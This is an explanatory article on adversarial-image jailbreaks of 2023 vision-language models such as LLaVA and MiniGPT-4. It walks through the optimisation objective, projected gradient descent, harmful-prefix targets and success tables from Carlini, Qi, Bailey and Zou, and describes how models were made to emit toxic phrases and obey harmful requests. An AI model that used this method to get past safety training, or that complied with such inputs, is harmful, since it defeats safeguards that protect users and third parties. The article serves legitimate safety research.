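# Attacks on Vision-Language Models with Toxic-Word Targets and Harmful Queries

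## What does it mean to attack a model through an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and responds in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language. In 2023, several research groups bypassed that training with adversarial images, which are pictures whose pixels have been altered by computation so that a model that receives them writes text it would normally not produce.

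Some groups wanted the model to output a toxic word, phrase or sentence chosen in advance, called a toxic-word target. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did this with several open models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Other groups wanted the model to answer harmful queries, which are requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised an image on toxic sentences and found that it also made models obey such requests. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) hid the harmful part of a request in the image and kept the text harmless. All three groups attacked small open VLMs of that year, such as LLaVA.

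### From pixels to words

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins two existing models with a small connector. A picture enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 150,528 numbers in total. One of the two models, the vision encoder, turns these numbers into embeddings, which are vectors that represent what the picture shows. It cuts the picture into small squares and outputs a vector for each. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

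A language model has its own embedding space. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. LLaVA maps the CLIP encoder's output Z into this space by multiplying it by a matrix W, called the projection. The result, H = W·Z, is a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as the token vectors. Vicuna, LLaVA's chat model, takes this sequence together with the vectors of the user's question and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete.

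*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the same layout plus a small network called a Q-Former, which condenses the picture into 32 vectors before the projection. Zhu and colleagues trained only the projection and left Vicuna and the vision components unchanged. They describe the projected picture as a "soft prompt". An ordinary prompt is a sequence of word vectors from a finite dictionary, but the projected vectors can lie between those word vectors, and the language model still processes them.

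Later models changed LLaVA's components more than its overall design. LLaVA-1.5 replaces LLaVA's matrix with a two-layer network and takes 336 by 336 pixel images, as *StableLLaVA* (2023) notes. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as a minimal template for joining a vision encoder to a language model.

### Safety training that covered mostly text

After pretraining, a language model imitates text from the internet, including abusive text. Developers correct this mainly through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In instruction tuning, they fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Vicuna was trained only with instruction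 tuning, on conversations collected from ChatGPT, and Qi and colleagues observe that it shares ChatGPT's ability to decline harmful instructions. LLaMA-2-Chat, the language model in the version of LLaVA that they attacked, was trained with both methods.

All this training was done in text, before a vision encoder was attached, and the later training on images had other purposes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations about images, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. Zhu and colleagues finished MiniGPT-4 with about 3,500 image descriptions. Neither dataset has a category for refusals. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) released VLGuard, which they believed was the first safety fine-tuning dataset for VLMs. Its training set has about 3,000 instruction-response pairs on 2,000 images. So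 whatever caution an open VLM had in 2023 came from its language model.

Fine-tuning a language model to handle images can weaken that caution. Zong and colleagues gave the same text, with no image, to Vicuna and to the LLaVA-1.5 model built on it. They used the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe questions that look alike. The smaller Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of them, and the corresponding LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5%. On AdvBench, a list of about 500 plainly harmful instructions, the shares were 3.3% and 6.5%. The measure is crude, since it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, but the difference was in the same direction for every model in the comparison. Removing the harmful samples that a classifier had found in LLaVA's training data lowered the 26.5% only to 22.5%. Either the classifier missed many samples, or fine-tuning on harmless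 pictures also makes a model refuse less often.

MiniGPT-4 avoided this kind of erosion because the Vicuna model inside it never changed. Without a picture, it behaves exactly as Vicuna does. Its weakness was image input, on which nobody had trained Vicuna to refuse anything. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes how even blank or irrelevant images can lead VLMs to answer prompts that they refuse as text alone. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) offers one explanation. In successful attacks, the projected vectors of harmful pictures lay further from the language model's vectors for dangerous concepts than in attacks that the model refused. This is a correlation, and the pictures had recognisable harmful content rather than optimised pixels, so the finding applies to adversarial images only indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks on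 Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) still describes safety alignment as "commonly strongest for text".

### Small changes that add up

Adversarial images are older than VLMs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data.

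Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why small changes to an input can fool a network. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of the weights is m. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε can match the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, which raises the total by ε·m·n. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. For an image with 150,528 inputs and an ε of 16/255, the total shifts by about 9,400 times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for this explanation to hold, and supported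 this by fooling several classifiers with changes computed in a single step.

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range. A budget of 16/255 lets each value move up to 16 steps in either direction, about 6% of the range. The formula for this limit is ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the norm is the largest change to any single value.

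Qi and colleagues altered a picture of a panda under budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, which cap the change to each pixel value. They also tried starting from random noise and letting the pixels take any valid value. Carlini and colleagues also started from noise, set an arbitrarily large budget, and reported afterwards how much the image had changed. They used the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Their distortion figures are not directly comparable with an ε of 16/255, because the ℓ2 norm combines the changes across the whole picture.

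### The common objective

To attack a language model this way, the attacker needs a number that measures how far the model is from writing the desired text. The model's own probabilities supply it. The attacker chooses target texts y₁, …, yₘ and looks, among the images within the budget, for the one that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | image, text)

Here p(yᵢ | image, text) is the probability that the model answers with yᵢ when it receives the image and the text. Its negative logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, so a small sum means that every target is likely.

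Shayegani and colleagues write the objective in this form and use it to describe contemporary attacks, though their own attack matches embeddings instead. The studies use different targets and accompanying text. Qi and colleagues use 66 derogatory sentences as targets, with no accompanying text during the optimisation. Carlini and colleagues use a toxic phrase as the target for the start of the model's response, with an ordinary chat message as the text.

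Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA by minimising the same kind of sum, which amounts to maximising the probability of good answers given an image and a question. They did this by adjusting the model's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

A two-token target shows how it works. Suppose the accompanying text asks for a description of the picture, the target is "Shut up", and each of its words is one token. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the phrase is the probability of "Shut" multiplied by the probability of "up" once "Shut" is there. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, an attack might go like this:

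| Image | p("Shut") | p("up" after "Shut") | Loss | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.001 | 0.60 | 6.91 + 0.51 = 7.42 | 0.0006 |
| Partway | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.61 + 0.09 = 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Final | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 0.93 |

At the start, nearly all the loss comes from "Shut", because "up" is a likely next word in ordinary English whatever the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues rely on a similar effect for longer text. They optimise only for a harmful opening, because they found that a model that begins its response with harmful text goes on to produce more.

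The model would almost never write "Shut" when given the unaltered image; it would begin with something like "The picture". To get the probabilities in the column for "up", the attacker therefore places "Shut" in the model's context as if the model had already written it. This technique, called teacher forcing, gives every target token a probability from the start. It also takes only one pass through the model to compute them all, whereas free generation would take one pass per token.

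During the test, the model no longer gets this help and has to write "Shut" by itself. With the final image, a model that always picks the most probable token will write the whole phrase, since both probabilities exceed one half. A model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will write it about 93 times in 100.

### Projected gradient descent, and who can run it

Each stage between the pixels and the output probabilities is a differentiable function, so the loss has a slope with respect to each of the 150,528 pixel values. The slope shows whether slightly raising or slightly lowering that value would reduce the loss. The gradient is the list of these slopes, and software computes it by working backwards from the output through the language model, the projection and the encoder.

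The usual method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. With a budget of 16, a value that began at 120 must stay between 104 and 136, so a move to 138 becomes 136. This pulling back is the "projection" in the name and is unrelated to the projection inside a VLM. The attacker then repeats the cycle with the new image. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds on batches of eight sentences, and Carlini and colleagues ran at most 500.

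Mądry and colleagues attacked classifiers by raising the loss on the correct label, whereas an attacker with a fixed target text lowers the loss on that text. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same attack with a single round, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that it underestimated how vulnerable networks are in the worst case. Many rounds do better. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and got very similar final losses. They conjectured that no method using gradients alone would find much worse cases. Their networks classified handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so the conjecture is less well supported for VLMs. If projected gradient descent fails on a VLM, a suitable image may still exist.

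Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which is possible for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 because their makers published the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, and so must learn from repeated queries or optimise an image on a different model and try it on the target.

Jain and colleagues use "gray-box" for access between these cases, where the attacker knows some component, such as the vision encoder. They classify the attack of Shayegani and colleagues as gray-box, while Shayegani and colleagues describe their access to the language model as black-box. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reader comparing "black-box" results has to check which part was hidden. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and 9 mix several kinds.

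### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Attackers can already send text to a language model, but images are better suited to gradient descent. The gradient may indicate that a slight shift in a word's vector would help, but the attacker can only swap in another whole word, and its effect may be quite different. Pixel values also come in whole steps, but the steps are so fine (1/255 of the range in an 8-bit image) that Carlini and colleagues treat them as nearly continuous.

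Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible images with the number of possible texts. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, which allows 256^150,528 images, or about 10^362,507. MiniGPT-4 represents such an image by 32 vectors, so the fair comparison is a text of 32 tokens. A dictionary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^32 such texts, or 10^128. If an attack can change each image value by at most 16/255, each value still has up to 33 possible settings, which leaves more than 10^228,000 images around a typical photograph.

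The larger number of possible images makes the difference plausible, because it gives an attacker more chances that one of them produces the target and more ways to improve a poor attempt. But the count does not prove the difference. Vast numbers of those images are so similar that the encoder gives them almost the same vectors, and the count does not show what share of images or texts would make the model misbehave. Both sets are also far too large to search exhaustively. In practice, an attacker needs a way to tell which changes bring an attempt closer to the target, and that has little to do with the size of the set.

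Experiments are better evidence. Qi and colleagues ran a text attack against MiniGPT-4 with the same objective and 66 sentences, but with 32 freely chosen tokens in place of the image. The text attack took about 12 times the computation, and its loss stayed higher than for even the most tightly constrained image. Carlini and colleagues tested two text-optimisation methods on cases where brute force had already found a solution. The methods usually failed to find one, and these failures were due to the search, not a lack of solutions.

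This leaves open how long the advantage lasts. Qi and colleagues say that they have no theoretical guarantee that images are the easier route, and that better methods for discrete text may narrow the gap. They also cite work by Zou and colleagues, published at about the same time, whose optimised text could jailbreak a range of language models. The results are best read as showing that images were much easier to optimise with the tools of 2023.

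### Two goals and two attackers

An attacker can use the same optimisation for a toxic-word target or a harmful query, but success means something different in each case. For toxic-word targets, Carlini and colleagues search the output for the chosen word and count a success if it appears anywhere. A success demonstrates control over the model but gives the attacker no new information, since the attacker had to choose the word beforehand.

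Someone with a harmful query does not already have the answer they want, so they cannot use it as the target. They have to optimise the image for something else, such as a set of toxic sentences, and hope that it also makes the model answer the query. Researchers then have to test the image with separate requests and judge whether each answer is harmful. They also need to know how often the model complies with an ordinary image, because a VLM with weak safety training will answer some harmful queries without any attack. They therefore cannot infer from a perfect score on toxic-word targets how a model would respond to harmful queries.

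Carlini and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user supplies both the image and the text and wants output that the developer has tried to prevent. This user has no reason to disguise the image, which may look like static. A malicious third party supplies only material that an honest user's system will process, such as a message to an assistant that reads the user's email. The third party's image may have to look ordinary, and it has to work alongside text that the attacker did not write. The honest user is presumably not asking for anything harmful, so a third party has more use for a fixed output than for an answer to a harmful query.

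The perturbation budget matters in practice mainly for the third party. Qi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pairs the image with harmful requests, and they acknowledge that the changes need not be imperceptible in that setting, but they still report results under three budgets. Carlini and colleagues also see no inherent reason to keep the distortion small, and they report its size to show how easy the attacks are. In both studies, the size of the distortion is best read as showing how little an image must change to alter the model's behavior.

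## Can an image make a model say a chosen toxic phrase?

An image could make the open models of 2023 say a chosen toxic phrase. Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter, and every attack made the model output the phrase they had picked. It is less clear how much this proves, because they let the image change without limit and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a single phrase. Much of their paper concerns text attacks that failed on a safety-trained model, and the image results help to explain why.

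### The question and how they measured it

Carlini and colleagues posted the first version of "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" on 26 June 2023. They call a model aligned if its developers have tuned it to be helpful and harmless. Such a model may behave well in every ordinary conversation and still fail on an input that nobody would type by accident. It is adversarially aligned only if it stays harmless on the worst input an attacker can construct.

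Some of the interest in worst cases comes from concern about future models. Carlini and colleagues cite alignment researchers who see sufficiently advanced AI as an existential risk, and reason that on this view an attack that works even once would be devastating. Their own aim is measurement, mostly without a particular attacker in mind, and they count any valid input that produces the forbidden output as a success.

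They needed a failure that a program could recognise, and chose toxic language because it is relatively easy to check automatically. They wrote the attacker's goal as

isToxic(Gen(X)) = true

Here X is the input, Gen(X) is the model's response, and isToxic checks whether the chosen word or phrase appears anywhere in that response. The test also counts responses in which the model swears and then says it was joking, and there were a few such responses. Each model was set to always pick its most probable next token, so that the same input gives the same response every time.

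This goal is awkward to optimise directly because scoring a whole response would take one pass of the model per token. Carlini and colleagues therefore optimised only the opening, which they call a harmful prefix. They do not report how often the model then continues in the same way. Whether it does matters little for a toxic-word target, since the opening already satisfies isToxic, but it matters a great deal to an attacker who wants the rest of the response.

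The phrases came from Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Jones and colleagues started with 1.8 million reader comments on online articles from the CivilComments dataset, each rated for toxicity by human annotators. They kept the comments that at least half of the annotators considered toxic and that were at most three tokens long. This left 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three, or 992 in all. Carlini and colleagues used a random subset of these and did not give its size.

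### Text attacks on three language models

Carlini and colleagues first tried to produce these phrases with text alone, using two existing algorithms, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA, which Jones and colleagues introduced, changes one token at a time. It ranks the possible replacements with a quick estimate, computes the true objective for the top few and keeps the best. GBDA replaces each token with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly, and converts the distributions back into tokens at the end.

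The chat format made the task harder than the one Jones and colleagues had designed ARCA for. In their experiments, the attacker controls every token before the output. A chatbot receives the attacker's text X inside a longer input, P_pre + X + P_post, and the attacker can change only X. P_pre includes the earlier conversation, and P_post ends with a token sequence that marks the start of the model's turn. Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from the Open Assistant dataset, cut each one after a random number of rounds, and let the algorithms choose up to 30 tokens, placed either before or after the user's question.

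The attacks targeted GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training; LLaMA, which also had no safety training; and Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA.

| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues call both algorithms largely ineffective in this setting. That is fair for Vicuna and for GBDA, but ARCA did well on GPT-2, and even on LLaMA when its tokens came last. They also say that success rates should be much lower here than in the original ARCA experiments, where the rate on GPT-2 was under 40%. Yet 84% is more than twice that, probably because the rules were looser in other ways. Jones and colleagues allowed prompts of two to eight tokens and required the model to output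 exactly the target, whereas Carlini and colleagues allowed 30 tokens and accepted the phrase anywhere in the response.

The attack's success rate drops from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna. The two models share the same origin and differ mainly in their fine-tuning, so the drop could suggest that fine-tuning made Vicuna resistant to attack.

### A test that always has a solution

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust, or that the attack is too weak to find the inputs that would break it. Carlini and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by adapting a method from Zimmermann and colleagues. They built test cases that they knew had a solution and checked whether the attack algorithms could find one.

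They chose the targets from outputs the model had already produced. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia, put many different token sequences in front of it (every possible sequence, or a random million where there were too many) and recorded which token the model produced next. Some texts almost always lead to the same next token, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". But if the text in front of "Barack" is "The first name [", the model may close the bracket instead. That closing bracket becomes the target, and the attack has to find a sequence that makes the model produce it. At least one such sequence certainly exists, because the brute-force search has already found it.

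Carlini and colleagues chose targets with a probability of one in a million and built eight sets of cases, in which the attacker controls 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They used only GPT-2, since brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. When the algorithms were given ten times the necessary tokens, for example 50 tokens in a case that 5 can solve, ARCA reached 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

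GPT-2 has no safety training that could explain these failures, and a solution existed every time, so the search itself must have failed. If ARCA misses nearly 90% of the solutions known to exist in an undefended model, its failure on Vicuna is very weak evidence that Vicuna has none.

If one random sequence in a million produces the target, an attacker who tries a million random sequences will succeed about 63% of the time, so even this crude method could have found the solutions. ARCA is not necessarily worse than guessing, because a million attempts take a lot of computation and Carlini and colleagues do not report how much computation ARCA used in comparable terms.

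The original ARCA experiments showed a hint of the same weakness. Some outputs may be impossible to produce with any prompt, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates for only those outputs that at least one run of any algorithm had produced. By this measure, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs for three-token outputs on GPT-2, and GBDA in 4%. ARCA therefore failed in about two in five runs, even though it controlled the whole prompt and a working prompt was known to exist.

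The test's targets are rare by design and much harder to reach than the toxic phrases. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded on 84% of the phrases but 11.1% of the test cases. An algorithm can therefore fail the test and still be good enough for easier targets. The test removed the evidence that Vicuna was robust, but it did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable.

### The image attack

The images supplied the missing evidence. Carlini and colleagues again used phrases from Jones and colleagues and prompts from Open Assistant, and they kept the harmful prefix as the objective. This time they optimised pixels by projected gradient descent, starting from random noise and stopping as soon as the attack succeeded. It succeeded every time:

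| Model | Attack success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion | Ratio to LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 | 4.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 | 2.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 (human feedback) | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 | 1 |

The last column is calculated from the reported means. The most informative comparison is between MiniGPT-4 and the text attacks on Vicuna, because MiniGPT-4 contains an unchanged Vicuna. The best of those text attacks had succeeded 8% of the time on the same kind of phrase. So Vicuna's fine-tuning had not removed its ability to produce the phrases. Some input vectors reliably made it produce them, but the text algorithms had not found words that would do the same.

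Carlini and colleagues label the Vicuna in their text experiments as instruction-tuned, but their link for it leads to StableVicuna, a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it is unclear which version this comparison uses. The argument holds either way, because they successfully attacked versions of MiniGPT-4 built on both kinds of language model. The mean distortions, 2.51 and 2.71, are also too close, given their spread, to suggest that human feedback made the attack harder.

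They write that LLaVA is ten times more vulnerable than the other models, and repeat this in their conclusion, but by their mean distortions it is only about three times as easy to attack as MiniGPT-4 and four and a half times as easy as LLaMA-Adapter. The factor of ten may come from squaring the distances, which would bring the MiniGPT-4 ratios to between eight and ten, but they do not mention squaring, and the ratio for LLaMA-Adapter would then be about 21. They also describe the variation across prompts as minimal, but for MiniGPT-4 the spread is 58% to 78% of the mean.

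A real difference remains, and Carlini and colleagues leave its cause to future work. One possible cause is that LLaVA's makers fine-tuned the language model on images, whereas MiniGPT-4's left it frozen. Another is that MiniGPT-4 condenses each picture into only 32 vectors, which limits how much an attacker can pass to the language model. The three architectures differ in many ways, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

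The distortions are very small. Carlini and colleagues do not give the scale of their pixel values, but if the values run from 0 to 1 and each image has 150,528 of them, the total distortion of 0.86 for LLaVA means a typical change of about 0.6/255 per value. For LLaMA-Adapter, the typical change is about 2.6/255. Saving the LLaVA image in whole steps of 1/255 would round away changes of about the same size as the attack's, and it is unclear whether the attack would still work.

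Carlini and colleagues also show a few longer conversations, which are selected examples with no reported success rate. With a normal image, MiniGPT-4 answered a request for a vile letter to a neighbour with a polite complaint about noise. With an adversarial image, it wrote a page of abuse. An adversarial image also turned a neutral description of a painting into an insulting one. In another example, the model refused to explain how to get away with murder until the image was changed, and then gave advice that they call rather poor. These examples support the observation that a response that begins harmfully tends to stay harmful, and the last one goes beyond toxic language to a harmful query.

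### What 100% means here

A perfect score is roughly what one should expect from an attack with an unlimited budget. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker without constraints can typically get past any defence in image classification, so researchers use that setting more as a sanity check than as a realistic threat. If the attack had failed, the first thing to check for would have been a bug.

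Unlimited attacks can also succeed without revealing a new vulnerability. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to repeat some harmful text. The equivalent for a VLM would be a picture with the phrase written on it, but the reported distortions make this unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing just 1,000 pixel values by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 16, several times the largest mean in the table, and legible writing would need changes of at least that order. The attack could have changed the image in any way but changed it very little, which is the best reason to take the score seriously. This does not show that the images could pass unnoticed among ordinary pictures, since the images began as noise and still looked like noise.

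Carlini and colleagues also do not report the size of the phrase subset, so the number of trials behind the perfect score is unknown. With 20 trials per model, an attack with a true success rate of 86% would still score perfectly one time in twenty. With 100 trials, an attack with a true rate of 97% would do so equally often. They link to the language models they attacked but name no repository for code or images, and the paper's page at NeurIPS, the conference that published it, lists only the paper and a supplemental file. In *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) accordingly list the work's scale as not reported and its data as not open.

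The target was also easy. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) later tried a harder task with a smaller budget, attacking a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. They sought one image that would make the model respond to any instruction with the same complete sentence, an invitation to download something from an attacker's website. They rounded each image's pixels to whole steps, tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation, and counted only exact matches. In a separate experiment, they optimised images to make the model begin its answers to harmful requests with an agreeable phrase, then judged by hand whether it went on to make a reasonable effort at 100 new requests.

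| Perturbation budget | Exact sentence | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0% | 4% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |

The middle column shows that full control over the output does not depend on a lenient test or on unlimited changes to the image. With changes of at most 4/255, the attack produced a whole sentence across unseen instructions in 94% of cases, though it failed completely below that limit. The Carlini study set no limit, so its 100% success rate would be the same for a model that gives way at 4/255 and one that holds out until 64/255. Its models can therefore be ranked only by the distortion each attack needed.

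Carlini and colleagues succeeded against LLaVA with typical changes smaller than the 2/255 at which Bailey and colleagues had no success. The two studies used different language models and measured the change differently, but much of the gap is probably because a phrase of one to three tokens is much easier to produce than an exact sentence. The Carlini attack also stopped as soon as it succeeded, which suggests that they optimised a new image for each prompt and phrase. Carlini and colleagues write that the attack worked regardless of the prompt, and Bailey and colleagues credit them with showing that an image works across prompts, but the Carlini description doesn't make clear whether any single image had to work for more than one prompt.

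In the right-hand column, the success rate on harmful requests fell from 92% at 8/255 to 64% with no limit on the image. Bailey and colleagues looked at the failures and suspected that the optimisation had become too good at its literal objective, so that the model produced the agreeable opening and then did not answer the question. A harmful prefix therefore seems reliable for starting abuse, where the model can simply continue in the same way, but less reliable for requests that need an actual answer.

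Carlini and colleagues expect their attack to pose little practical danger in the short term. It requires the model's weights, and anyone who wants toxic text from an open model can usually download the base model from before its safety training and prompt that instead. They compare their work to cryptanalysis because they expect that designing secure aligned models, like designing secure ciphers, requires knowing how they fail.

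### The conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better text attack might make an aligned language model produce harmful output. Their images had shown that some input vectors make these models misbehave, and their brute-force test had shown that existing algorithms miss solutions made of ordinary tokens. These results did not prove the conjecture. Image vectors can lie between those of real tokens, so it was possible that no words could reproduce the harmful inputs.

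About a month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), a group that included Carlini and Nasr, provided an answer in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm in the same family as ARCA, and they attribute its success to a careful combination of known elements. For their benchmark, AdvBench, they wrote 500 harmful strings averaging 16 tokens, and they attacked the first 100 with 20 adversarial tokens each. They counted a success only if the model output the exact string.

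GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and on 57% with LLaMA-2-Chat of the same size. GBDA, which Carlini and colleagues had also tried, scored 0% on both. The best earlier method in the comparison, AutoPrompt, reached 25% on Vicuna and 3% on LLaMA-2-Chat. This confirms the diagnosis from the brute-force test more directly than the images could, because only the search algorithm changed while the model and the strings stayed the same. GBDA's 0% was therefore not evidence that Vicuna was safe. The comparison with the earlier 8% is looser. The new targets were longer and the test was stricter, but the adversarial tokens made up the whole user message, with no harmless conversation around them.

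Zou and colleagues also adapted the harmful prefix. They observe that with images, specifying the first token of the response was often enough. In text this is risky, because the algorithm may find a prompt that makes the model ignore the request and do something else. They therefore aimed for an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, and most later work on harmful queries used some form of that idea. In a talk from the same year, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) presented the whole sequence as one argument. The talk starts with the image attack as a warm-up, moves through the failed text attacks and the brute-force test to GCG, and concludes that aligned language models are not adversarially aligned.

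The cautious version of the conjecture was therefore correct. The paper's abstract has a bolder version, in which text attacks might reach the same level of control as images. The evidence on that was mixed for several years, and the size of the gap between text and images depended heavily on what counted as success. When Bailey and colleagues ran GCG against their LLaVA model, it produced the exact target sentence for 13.5% of instructions, compared with 99% for an image with a budget of 8/255. Most of the failures contained the sentence followed by stray tokens, so the substring test of Carlini and colleagues would have counted them as successes. On harmful requests, GCG reached 82%, which is below the best images but above the image with an unlimited budget.

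In early 2025, researchers were still pessimistic about automated text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues wrote that these attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time, even on undefended models, and that human attackers do better. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr from the original paper, described optimisation over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Later progress came partly from automating the research. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised text attacks that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The best of them made a model trained to resist such attacks output a fixed word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method. Carlini and colleagues had already reached 100% for a single chosen word using images in June 2023.

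## Can an image trained on toxic sentences make a model obey harmful requests?

An image trained on toxic sentences could make the open models of 2023 obey harmful requests. Qi and colleagues optimised an image only to make MiniGPT-4 write 66 insulting sentences. When they paired the image with a harmful request, the model also became much more likely to write disinformation and help with violent crime. Their study, presented at AAAI 2024, is the main evidence linking toxic-word targets to compliance with harmful queries. Later researchers reproduced the effect but found that some of the harmful text did not address the user's request.

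### Sixty-six insults

Qi and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a universal image, one that works with any harmful request, including requests the attacker never considered while making it. One skilled person with access to the model's weights could make such an image, and anyone else could download it and submit it with their own request.

To get the sentences, they asked an early LLaMA model, which had no safety training, for vicious remarks about particular groups. They removed the repetitive and harmless ones by hand and kept 66: 21 about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity. They added written requests only after optimising the image, and used the same image for all of them.

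In one example, Qi and colleagues altered a picture of a panda by at most 16/255, then sampled and read 100 responses to each of two requests. With the unaltered panda, the model refused to write a hateful speech about humanity 98% of the time and refused to help someone get away with murder 70% of the time. With the altered panda, it obeyed the speech request 83% of the time and the murder request 78% of the time. The first result is not very surprising, since the speech resembles the 17 sentences about the human race, but the murder request has no counterpart among the insults.

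### The 40 requests

For a broader test, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories: attacks on identity groups, disinformation, violence and crime, and hostility to humanity. They sampled ten responses to each instruction from MiniGPT-4 and judged by hand whether each response contained the requested harmful content. The table shows the share of responses they judged harmful.

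| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| Image, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Image, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
| Image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82.3% |
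| Optimised text instead of an image | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% |

The last column is a calculation. Qi and colleagues do not give the number of instructions per category, but all their percentages except one (50.1%) fit 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions with ten responses per instruction, and these counts add up to 40.

MiniGPT-4 complied with about 40% of harmful requests when given an ordinary image of a panda, and the strongest attack image roughly doubled that rate. For requests about violence and crime, the model complied half the time without any attack.

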